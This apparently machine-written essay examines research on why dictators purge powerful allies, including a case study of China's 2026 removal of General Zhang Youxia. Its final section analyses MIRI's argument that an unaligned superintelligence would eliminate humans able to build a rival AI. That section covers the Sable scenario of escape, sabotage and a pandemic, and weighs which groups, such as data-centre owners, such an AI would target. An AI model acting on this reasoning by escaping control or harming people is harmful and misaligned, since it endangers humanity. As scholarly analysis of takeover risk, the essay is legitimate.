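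The study follows 289 people in 32 ruling bodies between 1948 and 2000. Dictators purged only 31 of them, in the following pattern:

| | Helped to lead the coup | Played a minor part or none |
|---|---|---|
| Military or security background | 14 of 82 (17%) | 4 of 114 (3.5%) |
| Civilian background | 1 of 9 (11%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |

The officers who had not led the coup were the safest people in the sample, although many of them had served at the top of an army or a security service. Their civilian counterparts were removed four times as often. This is a serious problem for the simple claim that rulers remove whoever is most able to challenge them. It is less of a problem for the removal rule, which also takes into account how much removing someone would harm the ruler. But the rule then predicts much less, because a general's regiments make him both more dangerous to keep and more damaging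 to lose.

Among people with a military or security background, those who had led the coup were purged about five times as often as those who had not. After adjusting for differences between leaders and years, Goldring and Matthews estimate the yearly chance of a purge at about 6.4 percent for the coup leaders and 0.5 percent for the others. The difference is large but based on few cases. Four more purges among those who had not led the coup would have doubled that group's rate, and in the main models the key result is statistically significant only at the looser 90 percent confidence level.

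This may also explain why military background seemed not to matter in the 2021 study. If dictators purge officers who have made coups and protect officers who have not, the average across both groups could be close to the figure for civilians.

Goldring and Matthews expected civilians who had led the coup to be the most likely to be purged, because they had shown they would overthrow a ruler and were easy to replace. That prediction failed, but there were only nine such people, and five of them were Czechoslovak communists who took power together in 1948 through a party they already ran. Another was Hafizullah Amin of Afghanistan, whom President Taraki kept and who later had Taraki killed.

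It is hard to say whether having led a coup is a sign of capacity or of willingness. Goldring and Matthews treat it mainly as a sign of willingness. But someone who has captured a prime minister or led troops into a capital has also shown that he can do it, and he knows which officers will follow him. The same ambiguity arises in Chile's junta, where Augusto Pinochet had reason to fear both the capacity and the willingness of Gustavo Leigh, the head of the air force, to challenge him. Leigh had helped to bring down President Allende in 1973 and had a loyal following among his airmen. He then objected to Pinochet's growing power, and there were rumours that air force officers wanted to make him president. Pinochet demanded his resignation and, when Leigh refused, had him expelled from both the junta and the air force.

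Rulers can badly misjudge who is dangerous, as Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr did in Iraq. He took power in 1968 with the help of two generals, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash, and pushed both out within a few years. Saddam Hussein had persuaded him that al-Tikriti was plotting. Goldring and Matthews do not count Saddam among the coup's leaders, because he commanded no significant forces in it. In 1979 Saddam forced al-Bakr to resign and took his place.

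### Ministers after a failed coup

In the largest study, Laure Bokobza and four co-authors used a dataset of over 23,000 cabinet ministers in 115 autocracies between 1967 and 2016 to see whom rulers removed after surviving a coup attempt. In *The Morning After*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, they report that an extra 8 to 11 percent of the cabinet lost their places in the following year. They measured a minister's capacity by his rank and the ministry he ran, and his loyalty by how long he had served and whether he belonged to the dictator's party.

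Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, reran the analysis with different methods and published the detailed estimates. In a normal year, a defence minister was about 5 percentage points less likely to lose his post than an ordinary minister. After a failed coup, his chance of removal rose by 20 points, compared with 16 for a foreign minister, 12 for a finance minister and 9 for an ordinary minister. That made him about 6 points more likely than an ordinary minister to be removed.

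Rank seems to matter mostly at the very top. The chance of removal rose by 37 percentage points for a prime minister or president who was not the actual ruler. It rose by only 11 points for vice-presidents, deputy prime ministers and other senior figures, about the same as for the most junior cabinet members, though the estimates for junior members are imprecise.

The most useful result comes from looking at ministers' importance and loyalty together. The table shows, for each kind of minister, how many percentage points a failed coup added to the chance of removal.

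| | Weak signs of loyalty | Strong signs of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| High responsibility | 20 | 7 |
| Low responsibility | 9 | 4 |

An important post roughly doubled the increase whether or not the minister seemed loyal. This fits the formula at the start, in which rulers multiply willingness by the chance of success. But the support is weak because neither figure in the right-hand column is clearly different from zero, so the true ratio there could be almost anything.

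These figures also suggest that a record of loyalty gives some protection. An important minister who seemed loyal faced a smaller increase in the chance of removal than an unimportant one who did not. The chance rose by 14 points for ministers with under two years of service, but by only 4 for those with more than six. This may be because most ministers could never lead a coup, so the ruler risks little by trusting them. However, Goldring and Matthews found no sign that long service protected anyone in the more powerful bodies of the 2021 study. Long service is also an imperfect measure of loyalty in both studies, since a minister may last because he is harmless.

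A failed coup is also an unusual time to look for purges based on capacity, because the ruler has just learned that somebody was disloyal. Some of the ministers he removes may have joined the plot or failed to stop it, and a defence minister had more opportunity than most to join it or stop it. The cabinet-wide figure includes everyone who was replaced, whatever the reason.

Oswald and colleagues confirmed the main results but found two weaknesses. The effect of a failed coup on the cabinet as a whole was no longer statistically clear when they combined the fullest set of controls with measures of how far the ruler had divided his armed forces. They also replaced failed coups with an estimate of the risk of a coup in each year, based largely on how recently and how often the country had experienced one. The results were similar when they compared years within a country, but when they compared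 years under the same leader, they found no clear link between risk and the turnover of ministers. Rulers may hold back from dismissing ministers when the risk is high, or the estimate may be too rough to capture what rulers know about the danger.

### Strong people at weak moments

These studies suggest that rulers purge some powerful individuals. Sudduth found that they purge when a coup is less likely than usual to succeed. The two findings are compatible because Goldring and Matthews compare people within a ruling group, while Sudduth compares the same country at different times. For example, a general may be much stronger than the planning minister even in a year when every officer is weaker than usual.

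As in Sudduth's model, a ruler who purges people prevents a future danger but risks a fight now. When the targets are temporarily weak, that risk is smaller and the benefit is almost the same.

In this example with invented numbers, a general and a planning minister each have a 30 percent chance of attempting a coup in the coming years if the ruler leaves them alone. The general's attempt would succeed 40 percent of the time and the minister's 1 percent of the time. Each will certainly fight back if the ruler tries to remove him. Just after a failed coup, few people would dare to join either man, so their chances of success are only an eighth as high. The ruler values each man's services as much as avoiding a 2 percent risk of a coup.

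| | Risk from keeping him | Cost of removing him in an ordinary year | Cost of removing him just after a failed coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 12% | 40% + 2% = 42% | 5% + 2% = 7% |
| Planning minister | 0.3% | 1% + 2% = 3% | 0.1% + 2% = 2.1% |

The ruler should keep the planning minister in every case. He should also keep the general in an ordinary year, because fighting him would be far more dangerous than leaving him alone. Removing the general becomes less dangerous than keeping him only after the failed coup. A researcher who looked at a hundred such regimes would find that rulers purged the most powerful people, at times when those people were least able to fight back.

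The pattern for defence ministers is much the same. Their posts were safer than most in normal years and riskier than most after a failed coup. But as The Journal of Politics Blog puts it, a failed coup leaves the dictator "both insecure (there was a coup attempt) and empowered (it failed)", so either suspicion or opportunity could explain these removals. The period after a successful coup makes it easier to separate the two, because nobody has yet tried to overthrow the new ruler. Sudduth found more purges in that period too, which suggests that opportunity matters even without a new reason for suspicion.

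A strong person can still be vulnerable if his colleagues would rather compete for his post than defend him. Goldring and Matthews note that the ruler also tends to know more than his allies, so he can choose when to act. If he removes one person at a time, he may never have to face the group's combined strength.

If rulers exploit their allies' weakness just after taking power, as this account suggests, they should purge founders mainly in the first years. Goldring and Matthews tested this and found little evidence for it. Their estimates lean in that direction, but not by enough to rule out chance.

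### Who is missing from the figures

All of these studies cover only people who had already reached the ruling group. If a ruler avoids appointing anyone who could replace him, as the models of deputies predict, the most capable people never appear in the data. He might see capacity as a serious threat and still have nobody left to purge for it. Comparing insiders with each other would then understate how much capacity matters.

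Some people are also too strong to remove. The 2021 study includes 16 members of the United Arab Emirates' Federal Supreme Council, and none was purged. The members are the hereditary rulers of the seven emirates, each with his own territory, and no president could easily dismiss one of them. This is only one case, and a monarchy differs from a junta in many other ways, but it fits Roessler and Ohls's argument about very strong allies. A study that only records whether someone was a founder or a soldier would miss this exception, because it groups moderately strong and very strong people together.

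These studies measure only one part of capacity at all well, a person's position, and its effect depends on the kind of position. People who were present at the regime's founding or led the coup that created it are more likely to be purged. Controlling the defence ministry seems to raise the risk mainly after a failed coup. At other times, commanding forces that the ruler needs may protect a person, as it seems to have protected the officers who joined juntas without having led the coup.

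Neither Goldring and Matthews nor Bokobza and her co-authors measured ability or popularity directly. Leading a successful coup takes some ability, but also a willingness to overthrow a ruler. High rank may reflect talent, or the ruler's belief that someone was too dull to be a threat. There is not even a rough substitute for popularity, although whether a coup succeeds may depend on what officers expect of each other.

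A good measure would have to date from before the purge, since a ruler who has removed a general has reason to call him incompetent and to discourage others from praising him. It might be the number of battles the general won, his examination results, or the number of officers who owed him their promotion. Without such a measure, we can't tell how often rulers follow Thrasybulus's advice to remove the ablest people, or whether they more often keep able people because they need them.

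## Purges that follow plots, performance or corruption

A ruler may remove an able and popular general for plotting, doing his job badly or taking bribes. If the ruler would have removed a weaker general for the same reason, the man's capacity to challenge him had little to do with the decision. Many purges that seem aimed at potential challengers may have one of these ordinary causes.

### Purges that answer real plots

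Dictators often have good reason to suspect plots against them. In the Colpus dataset of coups, about half of all attempts since 1946 failed, and each failure left a ruler in office among people who had just tried to overthrow him. *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, which accompanies a study of how dictators concentrate power, treats it as known that purges follow failed coups.

Plots could also explain why rulers purge powerful people at higher rates. Suppose a ruler has 10 generals and 90 desk officers, and removes only proven plotters. Three generals plot because they think they could win, and one desk officer plots out of spite. The ruler therefore purges 30 percent of the generals and about 1 percent of the desk officers. A researcher who never saw the police files would conclude that he was targeting people for their power. Goldring and Matthews's check for people who had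 joined a coup attempt only partly solves this problem, because it misses plots that the police broke up in secret.

If a purged officer later takes power, that doesn't prove he was plotting when he was purged. In 1970 Bolivia's ruler, General Ovando, removed General Torres as chief of staff of the armed forces amid rumours that left-wing officers were planning a coup. By 1971 Torres was president. He may have been plotting all along, losing his post may have turned him against Ovando, or he may have been one of the few officers strong enough to take over when the chance came.

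### Purges that punish poor performance

Montagnes and Wolton (2019) argue in *Mass Purges* that a dictator can also use purges to motivate subordinates and to replace those who do not share his aims. The paper covers purges of thousands of party members or bureaucrats, such as the periodic expulsions from the Soviet Communist Party. The most common accusation in those expulsions was opportunism, meaning that someone had joined the party for access to special shops and reserved jobs.

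In their model, some officials are committed to the ruler's aims and others are not. The ruler cannot tell which are which. The model runs as follows:

1. The ruler decides how severely he will punish anyone he purges, from a fine to deportation or worse.
2. Each official decides how hard to work at a task, such as meeting a quota. The harder he works, the more likely he is to succeed.
3. The ruler sees who succeeded and who failed, but not how hard they worked. He chooses what share of each group to purge and replaces them with newcomers.

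When the ruler purges only people who failed, an official's effort is

effort = value of success to him + chance of a purge if he fails × (value of keeping his place + severity of the punishment)

A committed official cares more about success, so he works harder and succeeds more often. An official's success or failure is therefore evidence of whether he is committed.

Harsher punishment makes everyone work harder, including uncommitted officials, which changes what the ruler can learn from the results. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 committed and 200 uncommitted officials.

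| | Mild punishment | Severe punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Committed officials who succeed | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Uncommitted officials who succeed | 20 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Committed share of those who succeed | 67% | 44% |
| Committed share of those who fail | 25% | 17% |

Suppose that 60 percent of the available newcomers are committed. Under mild punishment, the ruler gains by replacing officials who failed but would lose by replacing those who succeeded. Under severe punishment, fear makes so many uncommitted officials succeed that a newcomer is more likely to be committed than a successful official is. The ruler may then purge some successful officials too, but only after purging everyone who failed, since he gains more from replacing those who failed.

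This happens only if the newcomers are much better than the present staff and if purges and violence are easy to carry out. If only a third of the newcomers in the example were committed, the same share as among the existing officials, successful people would be safe however severe the punishment. Montagnes and Wolton suggest that Stalin had better newcomers available in the 1930s, because hundreds of thousands of students had graduated from Soviet schools since 1928 and were more loyal to him.

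Harsher purges need not be larger. In the example, 240 officials fail under mild punishment and 120 under severe punishment. A ruler who purges two thirds of those who fail in the mild case removes 160 people, more than if he purged everyone who fails in the severe case. The historical figures are at least consistent with this. Soviet purges in the 1930s were much more violent than Chinese party purges under Mao, but the Soviet party expelled 5 to 22 percent of its members at a time and the Chinese party 9 to 23 percent.

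The political scientist Frederick Teiwes, whom Montagnes and Wolton quote, wrote of the Stalinist purges that "even enthusiastic compliance is no guarantee of safety". Stalin remarked that saboteurs disguised themselves by over-fulfilling the plan. In the model, successful officials are always at least as safe as failures, and usually safer, which is contrary to Thrasybulus's advice, although these remarks can sound like it. If the ruler in the severe case purged all 120 failures and 45 of the 180 successes, more than a quarter of his victims would have good records. Someone who read only the list of victims might think that he was targeting able officials, although he had purged every failure and only a quarter of the successes.

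Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing how often strong and weak performers in similar posts were purged. The purge rate rises with performance under Thrasybulus's rule and falls with it in Montagnes and Wolton's model.

Montagnes and Wolton acknowledge that their model has "little to say about elite purges". None of its officials can overthrow the ruler. They are also all equally talented, so success reflects effort, not ability. Montagnes and Wolton also consider a ruler who cares about his own survival instead of his officials' output, and the pattern of purges stays the same. In that version, the danger comes from the total number of uncommitted officials, and no individual is more dangerous than another.

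A ruler could sensibly follow both rules, because success can make an official seem more loyal and also make him more powerful. Suppose a ruler thinks that a general has a 10 percent chance of attempting a coup and that an attempt would have a 10 percent chance of success, so the risk of a successful coup is 1 percent. The general then wins a battle. Because he fought hard, the ruler now sees only a 5 percent chance that he will attempt a coup, but his new fame raises the chance of success to 40 percent, so the risk doubles to 2 percent. A factory manager who beats his quota also looks more loyal but is no better able to seize the capital, so the ruler has reason to promote him even while worrying about the general.

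One finding in *Purging Militaries* is weak evidence against the idea that large military purges improve performance. In the five years after a dictator purged more than 100 officers at once, government forces tended to kill fewer civilians. Sudduth takes this to mean that the purges left the forces less able or less willing to carry out repression. But the forces might also have killed fewer civilians because they were better disciplined or because there was less unrest to suppress.

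### Why the official charge settles little

A ruler can choose the charge for its effect on the public. Accusing a popular colleague of bribery makes him look like a reformer and spares him from admitting that he feared the colleague, which would make him look weak. Sudduth notes that dictators can cite incompetence or crime even when they plainly mean to increase their own power, and gives Xi Jinping of China as an example.

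A pretext can also be true. Suppose that 18 of a country's 20 top generals take bribes, and the ruler removes the five with the largest followings. If those five are as corrupt as the rest, four or five of them will be guilty, and an honest court could convict them. An observer still could not learn from the trials why the ruler chose these five, and would have to look at the bribe-takers he left in office.

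Corruption can also add to a person's capacity to challenge the ruler. A general who sells promotions fills the army with officers who got their posts through him. Because they paid, they may feel little gratitude, but they share a secret with him and could lose their posts if he loses his. A ruler who removed him might be both fighting corruption and breaking up a network, and might not know which motive mattered more.

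The charge may also understate the political danger. A ruler who has uncovered a plot among his generals may prefer to call it bribery, because other discontented officers who heard of the plot would learn that they were not alone. Montagnes and Wolton similarly suggest that accusations of opportunism in the Soviet party may have hidden substantial opposition. So an official charge of corruption or plotting does not show whether there was a plot.

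If a ruler accuses nearly everyone he removes of corruption, the accusation is weak evidence that corruption was the reason. Police files and private letters, which sometimes emerge after a regime falls, would be better evidence, but they show only what the ruler believed. He could not observe his allies' loyalty directly, and someone may have misled him, as Saddam Hussein misled al-Bakr about al-Tikriti.

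### Coding the reasons for 1,007 purges

The Military Purges in Dictatorships dataset, which *Purging Militaries* introduces, is the most systematic attempt to record why dictators remove officers. It records 1,007 purges between 1965 and 2005 and covers 566 leaders in 116 countries, including leaders who never purged their officers. Research assistants read reports from four large news organisations and a digest of world events, and assigned each purge one or more reasons. A second assistant then checked every case, and Sudduth reviewed them all. The main codes are as follows:

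| Reason | When the coders apply it |
|---|---|
| Rival | The target is popular among other elites, a potential successor, or close to a rival of the ruler |
| Policy critic | The target criticised the ruler's policies, preferred different ones or refused to carry them out |
| Suspected plotter | The target reportedly planned a coup or assassination, or the ruler feared a coup |
| Failed coup | The target took part in a failed attempt or had links to those who did |
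| Incompetence | The target performed poorly, missed policy goals or was negligent |
| Crime | The target committed offences such as bribery, smuggling or human rights abuses |

Other codes cover purges along ethnic lines, purges of people tied to the previous government, and cases with no information about the reason.

*Purging Militaries* breaks the purges down by region, year and type of leader, but not by reason. The separate data files could provide a count for each reason, but those counts would not show what share of purges each explanation accounts for. One purge can have several reasons, so the counts could add up to well over 1,007.

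The purge of Jordan's army in 1999 shows how the codes overlap. King Hussein had unexpectedly made his son Abdullah his heir in place of his brother, Prince Hassan. Hassan was accused of corruption, of trying to put his own men in senior posts and of promising officers quick promotion in return for their support. The army then lost about 92 officers suspected of loyalty to him. The *Purging Militaries* case notes record the removal of a popular figure, the removal of people loyal to him, and action against a plot. Each label is reasonable, but they don't show whether the purge would have happened if Hassan had been just as popular and had not sought anyone's support.

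A deeper problem with the code for rivals is that it assumes popularity leads to purges, which a test of Thrasybulus's advice would need to establish. Sudduth describes its targets as people who are popular among other elites "and thus are suspected" of being potential threats. When a ruler removes a popular officer, the coder infers that he did so because the officer was popular. A high count would therefore partly reflect the coders' own belief that rulers fear popular men. The *Purging Militaries* codebook also applies the code when the ruler gives the post to someone more loyal, which he might do whatever his reason for the dismissal.

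The code can miss cases too. In 1971 Bolivia's new president, Hugo Banzer, removed his interior minister, Colonel Andrés Selich, a powerful man who had played a key part in bringing Banzer to power. Selich closely fits the description of a dangerous first-generation elite, but the published case note describes the purge only as part of a cabinet reshuffle.

Sudduth leaves it to other researchers to decide which reasons count as political, and she excludes purges for incompetence or crime from her own analysis of repression. Excluding them makes sense if those charges are usually honest, but if rulers often use them as pretexts, it leaves out some of the purges that matter most for this question. Including them all would count people who really were incompetent or criminal as political victims. Researchers can run the analysis both ways, and a result that holds in both is more believable.

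The dataset also lists only purges, so it cannot by itself show whether popular officers were in more danger than unpopular ones. A better test would have coders rate every senior officer's popularity without knowing what later happened to him.

### General Zhang Youxia

China's removal of General Zhang Youxia shows how hard it is to identify the reason for a purge, even a recent and prominent one. Zhang was a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and a member of the party's Politburo. According to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026), people had long seen him as Xi Jinping's closest military ally, and he was one of the few leading Chinese officers with combat experience.

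The investigation announced in January 2026 also covered General Liu Zhenli, the chief of staff of the commission's Joint Staff Department. The authorities removed both men from the state commission in late August. CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026) reported that state media first gave details of the cases on September 21. The Politburo expelled them from the party that day, though the Central Committee still had to confirm the decision at a full meeting. The commission had already decided to expel them from the military.

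The official charges cover nearly every explanation for the purge. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that investigators found the two men had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal and dishonest to the party, and taken huge bribes for helping others win promotion. It also accused them of dereliction of duty, but not of planning a coup.

Each explanation predicts something different about the parts of the case that remain hidden:

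| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to challenge | Xi removes commanders with large followings whether or not they are unusually corrupt | Equally corrupt generals with no following who kept their posts, and successors too weak to threaten Xi |
| Disloyalty | Xi learned something specific about Zhang's intentions before January 2026 | Messages, meetings or troop orders from before the investigation |
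| Corruption | Xi acts against bribery on this scale whoever commits it | Payment records, and similar cases against officers with little influence |
| Poor performance | Zhang's removal follows failures in training, equipment or readiness | Critical internal reviews from before the investigation, and successors chosen for their results |

Evidence beyond the official statement supports the corruption explanation. Xi has been running an anti-corruption campaign since 2012, and China has given two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, suspended death sentences for graft. Zhang once ran the department that buys the armed forces' weapons, and Li succeeded him there. Investigators tracing the money in Li's case could have reached Zhang without anyone setting out to remove him.

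The purge also fits the capacity explanation. Zhang had high rank, a long career in which to gather followers, and a war record that few colleagues could match. His closeness to Xi did not protect him, as one would expect if a record of loyalty counts for little once someone is powerful enough. But Xi had tolerated that power for years, and he could have waited for Zhang, who was 75 when the investigation began, to retire. Perhaps Xi feared Zhang's influence on the choice of new leaders at the party congress due in 2027, or had only just come to believe that Zhang was disloyal.

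The charge of forming cliques may be the most informative of the official accusations. *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry, 2026) describes it as "unprecedented", and we can learn more from an unusual charge than from one the authorities bring against almost everybody. The charge amounts to accusing Zhang of having his own following. That would have made him more able to challenge Xi, and Xi may also have read it as a sign that he intended to. The charge therefore makes a purely financial motive less likely, but it does little to distinguish a purge for capacity from one for disloyalty.

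One of the two generals was also accused of leaking data on nuclear weapons to the United States, according to *Κίνα* (Τραφαλής, 2026), a late-August article on HuffPost's Greek site. Xinhua's September statement did not mention the allegation, but that is only weak evidence that it is false, since a government might well keep such a leak secret. If the allegation is true, Xi had a strong reason to act that had nothing to do with rivalry.

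Poor performance alone is the least convincing explanation. The charge of dereliction gives it some support, but Xi gave up one of his few commanders with experience of war, and officials do not usually face prosecution just for disappointing results. The public evidence does not show which of the other explanations mattered most. The case has gone to military prosecutors, but even a bribery conviction would not show whether Xi would have spared an equally corrupt general who had no following.

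## The argument that an AI would judge humans by their capacity to build a rival

The claim that an unaligned superintelligence would treat humans as Periander treated the leading men of Corinth depends entirely on its premises, because nobody has built a superintelligence whose decisions could be studied. With a purge like Zhang's, investigators can at least look for the payments and messages behind it.

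### Where the argument comes from

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. He wrote his 2023 post to explain why an AI that was completely indifferent to humans would kill them. His main reasons are that the AI could burn living things for energy and that, even if it didn't, the Earth would freeze once the AI enclosed the sun to collect its power. He then adds that humans could create a rival, since people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. The second AI might be able to challenge the first even if humans could not.

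MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, *The Problem*, also gives this as one of several reasons an AI would wipe out humans. The others are that it would want the resources humans need to live, and that its fast-growing machinery could make the planet too hot for them. Under "competition for control", MIRI argues that humans could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals, and that an AI with an easy way to get rid of all its rivals for good would probably take it. MIRI accepts that an AI might be too powerful to see humans as a threat, but expects it to wipe them out anyway as a side effect, so its warning does not depend on the argument about rivals.

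Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents indifference as the book's central idea. People destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, not because they wish the orangutans harm. The worry about rivals appears in the book's story about Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that made it. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable spends months gathering money and human helpers. Competing AI development then becomes its "primary concern", and it sabotages other AI companies.

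Soares and Yudkowsky touch on the same idea in the book's online resources. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they warn against giving absolute power to a mind that might kill its neighbours or "prevent any neighbors from ever coming into existence". The second would be purely preventive, because neighbours who don't exist yet cannot have done anything wrong.

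Neither Soares's post nor *The Problem* mentions purges. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels for the dangers of AI, notes that revolutionaries as different as the Jacobins and the Bolsheviks all set out to "purge or neutralize rival centers of force", and predicts that an AI with large-scale aims would seek control for similar reasons. But the essay is about why power is useful for almost any goal, and doesn't argue that an AI would sort humans by what they could build. The detailed comparison with purges comes from outside these works, so a flaw in it would not by itself refute Soares or MIRI.

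Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* compares an AI takeover to a coup in which humans are in charge and the AI is a plotter who behaves well to avoid discovery. On this view, humans are the first to face the ruler's problem of spotting hidden plotters, and the AI would face it next if it won.

### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The AI has goals that a rival AI could thwart.
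2. Humans could build a rival AI.
3. The AI cannot rely on their never doing so.
4. Stopping them would cost the AI less than living with the risk.

If all four hold, the AI has reason to act against people who could build a rival, even if none of them is trying to. A "goal" here need not involve feeling. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps working towards a win whatever its opponent does and captures pieces without hating them.

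The table sets each premise beside its counterpart in the argument about rulers.

| The AI | The ruler | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| A rival AI could thwart its goals | A coup could cost him his power or his life | Well, provided that a rival could catch up or do serious harm |
| Humans could build a rival | A general could seize the capital | Loosely, because the general would rule, while humans would create something that might |
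| It cannot rely on humans never building one | He cannot see what his allies want, or count on their loyalty or promises to last | Well, and the AI has the further worry that people might build a rival by accident |
| Stopping humans costs less than living with the risk | Removing an ally costs less than keeping him | Uncertain, because it depends on how much the AI needs humans and what it would do to them |

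The rule for removing an ally then becomes:

chance that people build a rival × chance that the rival wins × loss if it wins > cost of stopping them

The argument includes the extra factor because humans would not take the AI's place themselves. Their closest counterpart in Herodotus's story is the mother of Cypselus, who could not have overthrown the oligarchs of Corinth herself but had a son who could.

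### Whether a latecomer could be a threat

MIRI's own picture of a superintelligence counts against the argument. As a minimum, MIRI suggests imagining a nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, adding about two hundred years of scientific progress every week. A rival that people finished a year after the first AI would start ten thousand years behind. MIRI cautions that experiments take time, so technology would not advance as fast as thought. But even if this slowed the first AI a hundredfold, it would still be a century ahead of the rival.

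Suppose people have a 1 percent chance each year of building a rival to the AI, and any rival has a 5 percent chance of winning. The AI's risk of defeat is 0.05 percent a year, but over a thousand years it adds up to 39 percent. A dictator who hoped to rule for twenty years would face a risk of 1 percent from the same threat. An AI that plans far ahead therefore has more reason to act against the threat than a dictator does.

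Now suppose that the AI's growing lead halves a rival's chance of winning every year. The total risk over all future time is then only about 0.1 percent, and seven eighths of it falls in the first three years. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that is slightly ahead and only recently pulled ahead. This fits the book's story, in which Sable turns against other AI companies within months, while it is still trying to get into biology laboratories, and becomes a full superintelligence later.

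A rival might still matter even if it could not win. It could force the first AI to share by destroying things the first AI valued, or by threatening to. A general with a modest chance of winning can demand a share from a ruler in the same way.

Humans also may not be the AI's most dangerous rivals. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears. If some of them had goals that differed from the superintelligence's, it would already have rivals, and acting against humans would not remove them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans could not steer these agents, which might cooperate with each other and exclude humans. Their reply is a good reason to doubt that the agents would protect people, but it also suggests that an AI among many would have to deal with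 the other AIs first.

The AI could also produce a rival itself. It would be better at AI research than any human, so improved versions of itself might be more dangerous to it than anything people could build. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its own retelling* quotes a passage from the book in which Sable makes versions of itself that are smarter in narrow fields, but "lobotomized so as to follow orders". Like the ruler in the model by Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo, Sable benefits from able deputies but can't risk having ones who might replace it.

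### Why goodwill would not exempt anyone

Unlike a general who launches a coup, people might create a rival AI by accident. MIRI holds that companies grow AIs through training and cannot reliably choose the goals that result. If so, a researcher who admired the first AI and tried to build it a helper could build a rival instead. In this scenario, people have already made this kind of mistake at least once, because they did not want the first AI to be unaligned.

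The case for judging people by capacity is in one respect stronger for an AI than for a dictator. A dictator who tests a general's loyalty is looking for hidden hostility. The AI would have to consider whether someone might build another superintelligence for any reason, including curing a disease or beating a competitor, and friendly people might do so as readily as hostile ones.

The argument assumes that it is hard to give an AI the goals people intend. If people learned to do this precisely, a researcher devoted to the first AI would build only what it wanted, so the AI would have some reason to value her devotion.

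Obedient people could still threaten the AI if they also obeyed others. An engineer who does what she is told will work on a rival if her government tells her to, so the AI would need to be sure of everyone who could give her orders.

Other people wouldn't know there was anything to oppose. In the book's story, as Kraus notes, intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI. The companies that Sable sabotages are carrying on their business, and their employees are neither loyal nor disloyal to Sable, because they don't know it is a threat. Not knowing how to build an AI is different, because someone who lacks that skill and can't help in any other way poses little danger.

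Goodwill counts for even less when many people could build a rival. Suppose that a thousand groups could each build one, and that the AI is 99.9 percent sure each one won't try in any given year. The chance that at least one will try that year is still 63 percent. With only ten groups, it would be about 1 percent.

Mearsheimer's point that nobody knows who will run a state in ten years was a weak argument against a single general, but it applies fully to humanity. Even if every living researcher sincerely promised never to build a rival, the promise would not bind people born later, and an AI that expected to last for centuries would have to consider them too.

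However, a superintelligence might be much better than a dictator at telling what people intend. If it could identify the few researchers who were going to try to build a rival, it would not need to act against the rest. It would have to repeat this with each new generation, and also predict who might build a rival by accident.

### Which humans could build a rival

Soares writes about "humanity", and MIRI about "humans", as if everyone had the capacity to build a rival. Read strictly, the criterion covers AI researchers, chip makers, owners of large data centres, and governments that could fund the work or seize the equipment, but not farmers or infants.

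Hardly anyone on that list could build a superintelligence alone. A researcher needs chips, and someone who owns chips needs people or software that can use them. So the capacity belongs to groups, and a person's share of it depends on how much worse the group would do without him. Suppose a company has a 40 percent chance of building a rival within ten years. Losing one of its two thousand engineers would hardly change that chance, but losing its only data centre, if it couldn't replace it, would reduce the chance to almost nothing.

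| Group | What they could contribute | How much an attempt would depend on them |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre owners | Chips and electricity that are ready to use | Heavily, if few others have as much |
| AI researchers | Methods, and experience of training large models | Heavily as a group, but little on most individuals |
| Chip makers | More and better chips | Little this year, but heavily over ten years |
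| Governments | Money, and the power to take over data centres | They could start an attempt or stop one |
| Farmers | Food for everyone else | No more than any other work depends on them |
| Infants | Nothing for about twenty years | Not at all for now |

The criterion would be useless if it counted farmers just because researchers have to eat. By the same reasoning, Thrasybulus's advice to Periander to kill powerful men would have applied to every peasant who had fed one.

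Governments are a special case because they could also prevent others from building a rival. MIRI wants them to be able to shut down advanced AI projects everywhere. If an unaligned superintelligence already existed, it might benefit from a ban that stopped anyone from building another. It would then have a reason to keep a government that enforced the ban, much as a ruler keeps officers who protect him from other threats.

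An AI no smarter than a very able human might still worry about rivals. The blog Bayesian Investor imagines one about as capable as Elon Musk, which might fear that a smarter AI would not share its goals. It might then warn developers about the danger or sabotage their work, even if it was not aligned with humans. It would target the people working on smarter AIs, as Sable does when it sabotages other companies. But Sable later starts a pandemic, which strikes people whether or not they could build a rival.

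### Where the capacity lies in 2026

The number of people the strict criterion covers depends on what it takes to build an advanced AI. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a handful of massive private companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, which the project regards as more capable than humans. So few can take part partly because of the computing power required. The fictional AI Sable, for example, runs on 200,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI.

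MIRI's plan for an "off switch" relies on this concentration. It would track the relevant hardware and allow advanced work only at a limited number of monitored sites. Kraus says that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips. Such measures can work only if building a superintelligence requires a large stock of chips that inspectors could find. If that is true, the capacity to build a rival lies in relatively few places, and an AI that controlled them would have little to fear from most people. This may change, because better methods could let smaller groups do the same work with fewer chips.

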